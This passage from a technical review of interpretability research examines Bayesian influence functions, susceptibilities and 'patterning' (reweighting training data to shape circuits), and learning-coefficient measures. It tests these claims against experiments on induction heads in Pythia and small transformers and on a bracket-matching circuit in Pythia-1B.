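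This reproduces the sign change, the peak and the order of the peaks from a single path through weight space, without a posterior. It probably also explains the short-removal experiment, since leaving "dog" out of a few gradient steps changes the loss on "sparrow" roughly in proportion to the gradient similarity.

The classical influence function leads to the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues computed it at each checkpoint of the toy network, with damping from 0.001 to 10 times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and report that it also shows the changes over time. This formula uses one set of weights and contains no between-phase part. The static view they criticise therefore comes mostly from computing influence only at the end of training, and one can compute it throughout training without adopting the BIF.

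The local posterior in the toy test probably did not contain two phases either. With the same tree and loss, the second derivative of the total loss along the training path never falls below about −3.9 in any direction. The plotted BIF used β = 1,000 and γ = 5,000, so the loss contributes at worst about −3,900 to the curvature that confines the weights, and the pull towards the checkpoint contributes 5,000. The sum is positive, so the local posterior has a single peak near the checkpoint. The BIF agreed best with retraining under strong localization and small steps, and strong localization also brings it closest to gradient similarity.

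The toy experiments support the claim that influence depends on the stage of training, but they are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) also finds that influence depends on time, using a different method that accounts for the order of the training data. It concludes that examples from the early and late stages of training affect the final model most.

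### Influence between kinds of token in Pythia-14M

For language models, Lee and colleagues used public checkpoints of Pythia-14M and 600 sequences of 55 tokens from the Pile. They estimated the correlation between the losses on every pair of tokens, because correlations were more stable across checkpoints than covariances. They sorted the tokens into classes and averaged the influence between classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens. The classes are similar to those of Baker and colleagues: word parts, word ends, formatting such as line breaks, induction patterns, left delimiters such as "(" and right delimiters such as ")".

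The influence between left and right delimiters changed sign during training. Very early on, tokens from each class helped the network predict the other, but this soon reversed, and the harm increased as training went on. The change resembles the one between "dog" and "sparrow" and may have a similar cause. A network that has learned only that brackets are likely in a certain kind of text would benefit from any bracket, but it would lose that general benefit as it learned which bracket belongs where. Left delimiters also came to have influence patterns like those of word parts, and right delimiters like those of word ends.

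Two classes can harm each other on average even if some pairs across them help each other. The average over all delimiters includes such pairs. When Lee and colleagues separated the brackets by type, they found that opening and closing brackets of the same type could help each other later in training. This was true of curly, square and angle brackets, but not of parentheses.

They also checked whether influence reflects the classes. They predicted each token's class from the classes of the 30 other tokens with the most influence on it, correcting for how common each class is. By the end of training, the predictions were better than chance for every class. The plotted results use the sampler settings that did best on this test, out of four combinations of inverse temperature and localization strength. The results were broadly similar for all four.

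The sampler had no burn-in, so the initial rise in loss can make unrelated tokens look helpful to each other. This could distort the size of the changes in influence, especially if the initial rise is larger at some checkpoints than others, but it can't easily explain a change from help to harm between left and right delimiters.

### Dating the induction circuit

The average influence for pairs of induction tokens began to change at about step 128, strengthened until around step 30,000, and then weakened. Lee and colleagues say this matches earlier work on when Pythia models learn induction, citing *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024).

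The early dates don't match. Tigges and colleagues identified the heads involved in particular tasks at each checkpoint, then scored how strongly those heads behaved like induction heads. In most of their models, which had at least 70 million parameters, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, or around step 1,000 at Pythia's 2.1 million tokens per step. By step 128, Pythia models have processed only about 270 million tokens.

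Other estimates also place the change later than step 128. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, places it between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models where Catherine Olsson and colleagues first studied it, which would be steps 1,200 to 2,400 at Pythia's batch size. For Pythia-14M itself, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) treats steps 1,400 to 1,500 as part of the period when induction heads emerge.

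The early change may have come from something simpler than induction. Lee and colleagues count any repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern, whereas Baker and colleagues had excluded pairs whose second token commonly follows the first. Lee and colleagues' definition would therefore include "of the" if the phrase occurs twice in a passage. One of the first things a language model learns is which tokens commonly follow each other, so it can predict "the" after "of" without looking back at the earlier copy.

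The public checkpoints are also too sparse to determine the timing. They are available at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then only at every thousandth step, so almost none fall in the most important period. Lee and colleagues therefore trained their own Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps.

Another, cleaner test used sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact repetition, with no tokens shared between sequences. A model can predict the second half only by copying from the first, so neither common phrases nor matching words can create a correlation between sequences. The sampler still used ordinary text from the Pile, and the test sequences were used only to record losses.

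The correlation between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. The correlations between first halves, and between first and second halves, hardly changed. The attention scores of the heads that later became induction heads began to rise just before the correlation between repeated halves did.

Losses on texts with no tokens in common began to move together when the network learned a way to predict both. This is the study's best evidence that influence can reveal a specific mechanism. However, the standard attention score changed slightly sooner, so influence did not give an early warning. The researchers also had to know about induction to construct the sequences.

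It is less clear why influence between induction tokens declined after step 30,000 in the public model. The heads may have changed. Tigges and colleagues found that heads in Pythia-160M often lose a function during training while others take it over. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that some induction heads later become heads that represent the task in a prompt.

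### Changing when the network receives extra weight on induction

If influence depends on the stage of training, giving extra weight to the same kind of token should have different effects at different times. Lee and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained for 15,000 steps. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for one period of 500 steps. All runs used the same initial parameters and data order, so they differed only in when this period occurred.

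| Period with extra weight | Effect on the induction heads |
| --- | --- |
| steps 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | they formed late or did not become stable |
| steps 2,000–2,500 | little change in when they formed |
| steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | they formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

Without extra weight, the heads formed around step 7,000. In that run, the BIF between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster afterwards. A falling BIF means the losses on these tokens are becoming more strongly correlated. So the extra weight worked best when the BIF was already falling quickly.

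The experiment is valuable because it changes training instead of only observing it, and the delay caused by extra induction data is surprising. But the runs share a single random start, so the effect of the early periods could be particular to this network. A fourfold weight is also far from the infinitesimal change the BIF describes. The useful periods were those shortly before the heads would have formed anyway. A researcher might have picked them equally well from the attention scores, and the study doesn't compare the BIF with that simpler method.

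Chen and colleagues take a different view of the same transition, concluding that induction heads form by "steady accumulation" once the network has processed enough tokens. They used a version of the classical influence function to find the training samples that most affect an induction head in Pythia-14M. These samples were spread evenly over the training steps, not concentrated around the transition as they should be if it depended on special data. When the researchers replaced influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training, all the replacements worked better than random samples. Induction heads continued to develop even when 95% of the samples in that period had no effect on the weights.

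The two results are partly compatible. Chen and colleagues varied where the samples came from but presented them at the same point in training, whereas Lee and colleagues varied when the network received the extra weight. The kind of data that teaches induction could be the same throughout training even if its effect depends on timing. Steady accumulation is harder to reconcile with the finding that extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads, because early exposure should have counted towards the total. The models and interventions differ, so neither study refutes the other. Repeating the timed experiment on Pythia-14M, with several random starts, would be a direct test.

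### Can a local posterior contain two phases?

The formula for a split posterior is exact, but it applies to a language model only if the sampled distribution covers both regions. The local posterior is designed to penalise distance from the checkpoint, which makes covering both regions difficult.

In the Pythia-14M experiments, the weakest localization was γ = 500, which reduces the log density of a region at a distance of 1 from the checkpoint by 250. With nβ = 256, the region would need an average loss about 1 lower than at the checkpoint to offset this, if the two regions are otherwise alike. That means multiplying the probability of the correct token by 2.7 on average. Yet a distance of 1 is tiny for this network, equivalent to moving each of the 14 million weights by less than 0.0003. A second phase could contribute only if it were extremely close to the checkpoint, had a much lower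 loss, or had a much larger volume.

Even if the local posterior contained two phases, the sampler would have to reach both. All four chains start at the same checkpoint and run for 200 steps. If they never leave the starting region, the estimate contains only the within-phase part. To estimate p, the chains would need to cross between the regions several times.

A peak in the BIF therefore does not establish that a phase transition in Watanabe's sense has occurred. It may instead reflect gradual changes in the gradients and curvature around the checkpoint, as it apparently does in the toy network. Lee and colleagues describe the connection between Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent as the main theoretical gap in their work.

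The recorded losses could help distinguish these explanations. If the posterior is split, the losses on the examples with the largest peaks should form two clusters across the draws, one for each phase, and weaker localization should make the second cluster easier to reach. If the draws form a single cloud at every setting, the within-phase part is enough to explain the peaks. Gradient similarity at the same checkpoints would provide another check that takes little compute. A peak that also appears in gradient similarity does not require a second phase.

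## Changing the training data to change the structure

Lee and colleagues chose the induction tokens in advance and gave them extra weight. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet propose calculating which data to change instead. A researcher specifies a change in the network's internal structure and uses the response matrix to find the change in the training data that should produce it.

### From a wanted structure to a change in the data

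The calculation starts from a list of observables, for example the component observable f_C of every attention head. Their posterior averages form a vector μ, the network's structural coordinates. Let X be the response matrix, now with one row per observable and one column per token in its context, and let dq list small changes in how frequent each token is. Each entry of X is a derivative divided by nβ, so

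dμ = nβ · X · dq

Interpretability uses this equation to find out how μ responds to the data. Patterning fixes the target dμ and solves for dq. With 16 heads and millions of tokens, many different changes in the data usually have the same effect on μ, while some targets may be out of reach. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse X⁺ covers both cases. It gives the dq that comes closest to the target and, if several come equally close, the one with the smallest sum of squares:

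dq = (1/nβ) · X⁺ · dμ

This is the form that Elliott and Murfet use. Wang and Murfet leave out nβ, which affects only the size of dq.

A singular value decomposition shows what the inverse does. It writes X as a sum of terms σ_α · u_α · v_αᵀ, where u_α is a pattern across heads, v_α is a pattern across tokens, and σ_α measures how strongly the two are coupled. Changing the data along v_α moves the coordinates along u_α by σ_α times as much, so the inverse divides by σ_α:

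dq = (1/nβ) · Σ ((u_α · dμ) / σ_α) · v_α

If the target is a single u_α, the reweighting to use is the matching v_α. To first order, no reweighting of the available data can produce the part of a target that is orthogonal to every u_α with a nonzero σ_α.

For a finite dataset, example i gets the weight ρᵢ = 1 + εsᵢ in the loss, where the sᵢ come from the formula. The researcher chooses ε, and if it is too large, some weights become negative. Elliott and Murfet therefore use the pseudo-inverse to find the direction of the change and choose its size separately.

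### When the coupling is weak

Suppose there are two structural coordinates and two possible shifts in the data, and leave out the factor nβ. The first shift affects only the first coordinate, with a response of 2, and the second affects only the second coordinate, with a response of 0.1:

X = [2, 0; 0, 0.1] and X⁺ = [0.5, 0; 0, 10]

Changing the first coordinate by one unit requires a data shift of 0.5, while changing the second by one unit requires a shift of 10. If the shift is the share h of a probe distribution in the training mixture, a value of 10 is impossible, because at h = 1 the probe data have already replaced everything else. Even 0.5 is large for a theory based on derivatives. A smaller shift of 0.1 would change the first coordinate by 0.2 but the second by only 0.01.

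Weak coupling also magnifies sampling error. If the estimate of the weaker response is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the calculated shift doubles to 20, while the same error in the stronger response changes its shift only from 0.5 to 0.51. Elliott and Murfet recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is a small positive number. With λ = 0.01, the shift for the weaker coordinate is 5 if the estimate is the correct 0.1 and 4 if it is 0.05. This makes the calculation much more stable, but a shift of 5 would achieve only half of the intended change.

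The small transformer's couplings also differ widely in strength. In the original model, the first principal component explains 95.75% of the variance, the second 2.24% and the fifth 0.24%. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of these shares, so a change of the same size requires a data shift about 6.5 times as large along the second component as along the first, and about 20 times as large along the fifth.

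### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet's first target was the second principal component, which contrasts the induction circuit with the other heads and gives induction patterns negative scores. They calculated scores for about 4,000 steps' worth of training data, then trained new models from scratch for about 20,000 steps, repeating the same data several times. In the loss, tokens with scores below −2 received a chosen weight, tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight varied linearly between those two scores.

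| Condition | Weight for scores below −2 | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repress-0x | 0 | almost none formed | 0.98% |
| Baseline-1x | 1 | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| Induce-2x | 2 | formed sooner and became stronger | 2.88% |
| Induce-4x | 4 | formed sooner and became stronger, often three | 2.16% |

Each condition had four models, but the variance shares come from one model per condition. The baseline models also reused their data, so the repetition can't explain the differences. Previous-token heads responded similarly.

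The effect on timing is clear, but the variance shares don't follow the same order. Quadrupling the weight produced more induction heads than in the baseline, yet the second component's share of the variance was smaller. The intervention therefore had a more reliable effect on when the circuit formed than on its nominal target, the final contrast between the circuit and the other heads.

The reweighting also raised the loss on the original data, which was lowest for Baseline-1x and highest for Repress-0x. Suppressing induction patterns also altered the heads' responses to word parts, word ends, numbers and left delimiters. Computing the scores took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the scores.

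The experiment also departs from the equation that motivated it. The equation describes a small change around one trained checkpoint, but the models started from random weights and used scores from a network that had already finished training. Following the second component exactly would have required lowering the weight of word ends whenever the weight of induction patterns rose, because their scores have opposite signs, but the experiment left the weight of tokens with positive scores unchanged. The equation also doesn't indicate whether a higher or lower posterior average for a head means that its circuit will form sooner. Wang and Murfet chose the sign based on their knowledge that negative scores marked induction patterns. The results show that these tokens influence the circuit, but the experiment isn't a quantitative test of the pseudo-inverse.

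### Would counting repeated pairs work as well?

A simpler explanation for the induction result is that Repress-0x removes most of the examples from which a network could learn induction, and the Induce conditions give it more of them. A researcher could do the same by searching the text for repeated pairs of tokens. Wang and Murfet's four conditions include neither this method nor a control that reweights the same number of random tokens.

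Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a much larger model, with 1 billion parameters. They removed a token from the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. This affected 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. To test copying, they gave the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it and had it predict the last token. Accuracy at step 5,000 was as follows:

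| Training | Accuracy on repeated random sequences | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Same number of tokens removed at random | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Repeated pairs removed | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The model trained without repeated pairs also developed fewer and weaker induction heads. The rule therefore reproduces the main effect of Repress-0x without using susceptibilities. The random control rules out the smaller number of training tokens as the cause. The main comparison used one random seed per condition.

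Susceptibilities might still identify useful examples that the rule misses. Şahin and colleagues point out that "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens with similar embeddings, so a model can learn some copying from pairs that don't match exactly. When they also removed pairs of similar tokens, final accuracy was 89% lower than in the normal model, compared with 66% under the exact rule. But the broader rule removed 52.5% of all tokens, many of which probably had little to do with copying. A method that ranked tokens by their effect on the circuit could be more selective.

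Chen and colleagues found some evidence that such a ranking is possible, using a classical influence function restricted to the weights of one head. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they deleted or duplicated the most influential training samples, usually about a tenth of the samples from the period when induction heads form. Deleting them made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The same changes to random samples had little effect. They also built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples as the selected samples, matched for properties such as entropy and type of text. The selected samples still had the strongest effect, so their influence scores contained more information than a count of repetitions.

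This supports the idea of selecting data by its effect on a component, but it doesn't show that selecting by susceptibilities would work equally well. In these experiments, the runs with deleted data and the runs with duplicated data ended with similar induction scores, so the selected data mainly changed how fast the heads formed. Repress-0x had a more lasting effect, probably because it withheld the examples throughout training.

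A direct test of patterning would give the same total extra weight, in separate training runs, to tokens chosen by susceptibility, tokens chosen by the repeated-pair rule, and random tokens. If induction heads formed sooner with the susceptibility-chosen tokens than with the rule-chosen ones, the compute-intensive susceptibility calculation would have an advantage over the rule.

### Removing one fin and growing another

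Wang and Murfet also tried to change the fin of spacing tokens on the small transformer's UMAP map. They chose the changes to the training data by looking at the map, without using the pseudo-inverse. To stunt the fin, they replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space, and every run of spaces followed by line breaks with a single line break. In the retrained model, the tokens that had formed the fin were spread out near one end of the map.

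To grow a new fin, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the original text, chosen at random, with runs of 1 to 50 such brackets. The retrained model's map had a second fin, ordered by the number of preceding delimiters. The retrained model's loss on the original text was almost the same as the original model's. The model with the stunted fin did slightly worse on the original text but not on text without long runs of spaces, so the damage seems to be limited to predicting those runs.

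These experiments test whether susceptibilities reflect a deliberate change to the training data. The stunted fin is good evidence that they do, because both maps used the original text and only the model had changed. The experiments only vary the number of examples, so they can't show that susceptibilities are useful for choosing data.

The map with the new fin differs from the original map in both the model and the text. Long runs of curly brackets are rare in ordinary text, so the original map had few of these tokens. Wang and Murfet don't show how the original model responds to the modified text. If that map also had a delimiter fin, the fin would reflect the new text more than anything the network learned from retraining.

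### Predicting which grids teach percolation

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a test in which the useful data were less obvious. The researchers trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids, one site at a time from the bottom row upwards. Each site is either occupied or empty, and every training grid percolates, meaning that a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from bottom to top. They made the grids by filling sites at random with probability h and discarding any grid that didn't percolate. In the main training set, h varied evenly between 0.35 and 0.6.

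Most sites don't affect whether a grid percolates, so the researchers focused on critical sites. A site is critical if, given what the model has processed so far, the grid can percolate only if that site is occupied. They calculated how the posterior average of the loss responds to h and isolated the part that comes from critical sites. This part was positive at every value of h and largest when h was small, which they took to mean that sparse grids are better for learning to percolate.

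Retraining confirmed the prediction. Models trained on a mixture with more sparse grids learned sooner to generate tall connected clusters, and models trained on denser grids learned later. The researchers also examined the loss, the size of its gradient, and the inner product between that gradient and the gradient for critical sites. None of these indicated the same choice of data as clearly, though the inner product showed some of the same structure.

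These comparisons are more informative than a baseline without reweighting, but they don't include a simple count of critical sites. A sparse grid offers fewer alternative routes, so it probably contains more critical sites. The susceptibility adds up the losses at those sites, so their number directly affects the result. Counting them might have led to the same recommendation without sampling from a posterior.

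### Choosing between two algorithms

In another experiment, Wang and Murfet train a transformer to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. Nested checks the order of the parentheses, while Equal-Count only checks that there are as many opening as closing ones. They disagree on sequences such as "))((", which the training set leaves out. A model's accuracy on those sequences is close to 1 if it has learned Nested and close to 0 if it has learned Equal-Count.

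Since both algorithms fit the data equally well, the one with the lower LLC is more probable under the free energy formula. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds in its favour are n raised to the power of the difference in LLC, where n is the number of training sequences. With the 200,000 sequences used here, a difference of only one half gives odds of about 450 to 1. The aim was to change the data so that the LLC of one algorithm rose relative to the other.

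The response matrix for this problem has two rows, χ_N for models that had learned Nested and χ_EQ for models that had learned Equal-Count. Suppose the target is to lower the first coordinate and raise the second by the same amount. If a and c are the squared lengths of the two rows and b is their inner product, the pseudo-inverse gives a data change proportional to

(a + b) · χ_EQ − (b + c) · χ_N

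Wang and Murfet simplify this to the gap χ_EQ − χ_N by assuming that the rows are orthogonal and equally long. Equal length alone is enough, because a = c makes the two coefficients equal. Correlation between the rows then affects only the size of the change, which is proportional to 1/(a − b). At a correlation of 0.9, the required change is ten times as large as for orthogonal rows.

The researchers computed susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences and compared the three models that scored highest on the omitted sequences with the three that scored lowest. The sequences whose susceptibilities differed most between the two groups suggested two types, both labelled as incorrectly nested.

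- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))".
- "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and closing parentheses are ahead for at least as much of the sequence as opening ones, as in ")))(".

Wang and Murfet generated more sequences of each type and used them to replace some of the original incorrect ones. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

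| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" | favour Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" | favour Nested | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained with the extra "almost nested" sequences learned Equal-Count. The other dataset moved the results in the opposite direction, though less strongly. This is Wang and Murfet's best evidence that susceptibilities can guide a choice of data, because neither dataset contains an example on which the algorithms disagree. The models therefore could not have learned the preferred rule just by seeing more cases that only this rule classifies correctly.

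The changes were far from infinitesimal. "Almost nested" sequences rose from about 0.5% to about 37% of the incorrect examples, and "almost equal" ones from about 4% to about 70%. Wang and Murfet suggest that the increase in "almost nested" sequences had more effect because they had been so rare.

Measurements of the LLC support only half of the explanation. As predicted, adding "almost nested" sequences raised the LLC of models that had learned Nested and hardly affected the others. Adding "almost equal" sequences should have raised the LLC of models that had learned Equal-Count, but it lowered the LLC of all models, most of all those that had learned Nested. Wang and Murfet suspect that the change was too large for a linear approximation. Another possible reason is that a susceptibility is not exactly the rate of change of the LLC.

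A simpler explanation fits both results. In an "almost nested" sequence, the order is correct until the last two tokens, so a model that checks nesting has very little evidence of an error. In an "almost equal" sequence, closing parentheses often outnumber opening ones early on, which makes the nesting error easy to detect. The counts are off by two in both types, so one dataset makes nesting harder to check and the other makes it easier, without a matching effect on counting. Someone might have designed these examples without susceptibilities, although that is easier to see in hindsight. Comparing the datasets with ones designed by hand or selected by loss would show how much the susceptibility calculation contributes.

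The argument from LLCs also assumes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and regard their results as further evidence for it. But on the original data, some runs learned Nested while most learned Equal-Count. With 200,000 examples, the posterior would give both algorithms substantial probability only if their LLCs were almost equal or smaller terms in the free energy offset the difference. SGD may favour the same solutions as the posterior but reach them with different probabilities. In that case, patterning could predict which way a change in the data will push training but not how many models will switch.

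## Whether these signals identify specific capabilities

In the parentheses experiment, accuracy on the omitted sequences showed which algorithm each model had learned. In ordinary training, researchers usually have no such score to check the signals against. If a head's susceptibility to some group of tokens rises, they still have to work out whether the model has gained a new capability.

### A test for a capability

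A signal identifies a capability if the model's score on some held-out task changes when the signal changes, and if removing the structure that the signal points to lowers that score. A task is held out if none of its examples were used to compute the signal or to choose which heads and tokens to examine.

The test needs both the correlation and the removal of the structure. Most measurements of a network drift in one direction during training, so even unrelated ones can be strongly correlated. Removing the structure tests whether it is connected to the score, but removing enough of a network makes it worse at everything. The score should therefore fall further than it does after removing an equally large, randomly chosen piece of the network, and further than scores on unrelated tasks do.

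The result also depends on how a component is removed. When Ji and colleagues set the outputs of all eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B to zero, the gap between the model's scores for the correct closing bracket and a wrong one halved, from 3.56 to 1.78. When they instead replaced each head's output with its average at that position in the text, the gap shrank by only 0.14. A small drop in the score also doesn't prove that a component was irrelevant, because later layers can counteract its removal. Baker and colleagues cite several studies of this effect, called self-repair.

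### Four premises

The argument from a signal to a capability has four premises:

1. A change in the signal reflects a change in what the network computes.
2. The tokens that respond most show which pattern in the data the change concerns.
3. The components that respond most carry out the computation for that pattern.
4. That computation is a capability that shows in the model's behaviour.

If all four held, a researcher could discover a capability without having thought of it beforehand.

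### From the signal to a change in computation

The best evidence that susceptibilities reflect the network, and not just the text, comes from retraining. When Wang and Murfet retrained the network on data with shorter runs of spaces, the fin disappeared from a map of the same test text.

Locating a change within the network is harder. Ji and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in one component's weights, then asked why this sensitivity differed between two checkpoints. They built hybrid networks that took the component's own weights, the layers before it, or the rest of the network from one checkpoint and everything else from the other. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the difference in sensitivity, the earlier layers for 35%, and the rest of the network for 44%. Late in training, a typical component's sensitivity rose because its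 input had changed, while the changes to its own weights alone would have lowered it.

Susceptibilities probably have the same problem. They also depend on the loss of the whole network, so a head's susceptibility can change while the head itself stays the same.

A signal can also exist before the network has learned anything. Ji and colleagues fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts a quantity from a network's activations, to the nesting depth of brackets. The probe explained 86% of the variance in an untrained network, because regularities in the text survive a pass through random weights. A probe for the distance to the last unclosed bracket explained only 3% before training and 68% at the end. The clusters that Gordon and colleagues found without using the loss suggest a similar problem.

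One can answer this objection by also computing the signal for an untrained network and counting only the difference. A weaker version of the premise then holds. If a component's signal has changed, something in the network has changed, though not necessarily in that component.

### From the tokens to a pattern

The most responsive tokens often have something obvious in common, as the clusters of months and closing HTML tags show. But researchers chose many of the labels in advance. For example, Baker and colleagues count a token as an induction pattern only if it belongs to an uncommon pair and neither token in the pair is on a list that includes "the", "to", "and" and "in". A different list would give a somewhat different pattern.

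A label can also describe only a minority of the tokens it is applied to. In Wang and colleagues' data, the first principal component seems to separate word starts from word ends. Among the 1% of tokens furthest to the negative side, word starts are the largest recognisable group, but they make up only 30.2%.

With clustering, researchers don't have to choose the groups of tokens in advance, but several names may fit the same group. To decide between the names, they could write new text that fits some of them but not others, much as Lee and colleagues did with repeated random sequences when they studied influence.

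Some patterns also depend on the tokenizer. The small transformer's vocabulary of 5,000 tokens splits "wavelength" into three pieces. A larger vocabulary can store many such words whole, so a network with one would have much less use for distinguishing parts of words from ends of words. The spacing fin is also prominent partly because of the tokenizer, and Baker and colleagues attribute the different treatment of left and right brackets in their categories to it.

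A capability such as closing brackets correctly shouldn't depend on the tokenizer, since the rule is the same however the text is split into tokens. To test whether a signal identifies such a capability, one could train two models on the same text with different tokenizers and check whether the signal appears at the same characters in both. Wang and colleagues recommend studying other tokenizers but don't propose this test.

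### From the components to a mechanism

The agreement between the second principal component and the induction circuit in four models is good evidence that responsive components can reveal a mechanism, but this evidence comes from a transformer with only sixteen heads. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues published the first comparison of loss geometry with an independently identified circuit in a pretrained language model. They tested learning coefficients and related curvature measures, not susceptibilities.

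#### The bracket circuit

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints. In the main task, the model read strings of four kinds of bracket, nested up to 16 deep, and had to predict the kind of each closing bracket. An algorithm can solve this task with a stack, which is a list that gains each opening bracket as it appears and loses its last entry when a bracket closes. Researchers therefore know exactly what the stack contains at every position and can look for those contents in the network.

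Ji and colleagues found the circuit using only interventions, so its definition does not depend on the geometry. They ablated each component in turn. They also started from an ablated network and restored components one by one until the network recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket. They then used attention patterns, probes and further interventions to assign roles to 26 components.

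| Stage | Components |
| --- | --- |
| Encode the current bracket | the MLP and all eight heads of the first layer |
| Update the stack | five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers |
| Read which type needs closing | five heads in later layers |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | one MLP |
| Adjust the final prediction | the last three MLPs |

Ji and colleagues tested the circuit by identifying 24 directions in the network's activations that encode the stack and deleting them from the outputs of the eight components that update it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. In a sample of ordinary text with 177 closing brackets, deleting the stack directions lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the model appears to use part of the same circuit outside the artificial task.

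#### Tracking the circuit through training

The main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, which is half the sum of the diagonal entries of a component's Fisher information matrix. It describes how much the predictions change, on average, when the component's weights move slightly in random directions. Ji and colleagues expressed each movement as a fraction r of the typical weight in the same weight matrix. They measured the change in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. For small r, the average divergence is r² times the trace. One of the circuit's heads had a trace of 0.050 at the end of training, so moving its weights by about a tenth of their typical size gave an average divergence of 0.0005.

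If geometry reflects mechanism, a component's Fisher trace should change when its causal effect does. Ji and colleagues measured the causal effect as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after setting the component's output to zero. They correlated changes in the Fisher trace with changes in the causal effect between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

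| Fisher trace of a component compared with | Median correlation of changes |
| --- | --- |
| its own ablation effect | 0.51 |
| the median ablation effect of all components | 0.50 |
| the ablation effect of another component chosen at random | 0.26 |

The middle row reflects a trend shared by the whole model. Over training, the Fisher traces of two components typically had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.47 for their ablation effects. Part of the correlation in the middle row is also specific to each component, since in 82% of cases a component's Fisher trace matched its own ablation effect more closely than that of a typical other component. But the correlation was hardly higher for the 26 circuit components (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49), so it could not have been used to find the circuit.

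Another measure, which Ji and colleagues call the gain Fisher, tracked changes in a component's own ablation effect almost perfectly, at 0.97. This is not very surprising, because the gain Fisher measures how the predictions change when one scales the component's output slightly, and ablation scales the same output to zero. The result shows that the effects of slight scaling and complete ablation change together, but it doesn't show that the geometry of the weights reveals the mechanism.

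A further problem is that the learning coefficient, when estimated at a high inverse temperature, barely tracks changes in the ablation effect within the circuit. The estimate then mostly counts the directions that the data constrain, which is close to the coefficient's theoretical meaning. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the ablation effect outside the circuit, but only 0.09 within it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component's effect grows mainly along directions that the data already constrain.

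A component can become far more important without any change in its learning coefficient. One example is a model that predicts a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean sθ, where θ is a weight with trained value 1. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for any positive s. Setting θ to zero changes the predictions by a KL divergence of s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 4.5 for s = 3.

#### Synthetic brackets and natural text

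Ji and colleagues also ranked the components at the final checkpoint by their estimated learning coefficients and compared this ranking with the one from ablation. They estimated the coefficients with a sampler that rejects some of its proposed moves so that its samples follow the target distribution.

| | Synthetic brackets | Natural text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 144 components | 0.64 | 0.16 |
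| Attention heads only | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| All components, with equal absolute movements of every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The drop from 0.64 to 0.16 suggests that the agreement depends on the text. The small sample of natural text can't fully explain the drop, because the same 177 positions gave a correlation of 0.56 under a different convention (last row). For the first two rows, the sampler moved each weight in proportion to the typical weight in its matrix. For the last row, it used the same absolute scale of 0.001 for all weights, which also changed the overall size of the movements. Conclusions about which components matter therefore depend partly on how equally large movements of two weights are defined.

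At these settings, the learning coefficient estimates and the Fisher trace gave almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.997 on both kinds of text. The comparison therefore does not show that the learning coefficient provides any information beyond ordinary curvature.

#### When samples leave the model behind

Ji and colleagues defined a region where samples make nearly the same predictions as the trained network. The KL divergence must be at most 0.02, and loss and accuracy may change only slightly. They then ran SGLD with standard settings on five components and the whole model, at four checkpoints each, with two chains per case.

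None of the 48 chains ended inside the region. At the smaller step size, the weights moved by a median of about three times their typical size. The estimated learning coefficient was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although the true coefficient cannot be negative. The gradient steps had in effect trained the network further on the small batch of test strings, so its average loss fell below the starting value.

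Stronger localization does not solve the problem. Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size required a γ of about 700,000. At that value, the pull towards the checkpoint far outweighs the loss, so the samples reflect the prior the researchers chose and contain almost no information about the network. Ji and colleagues therefore enforced the region directly by discarding samples outside it.

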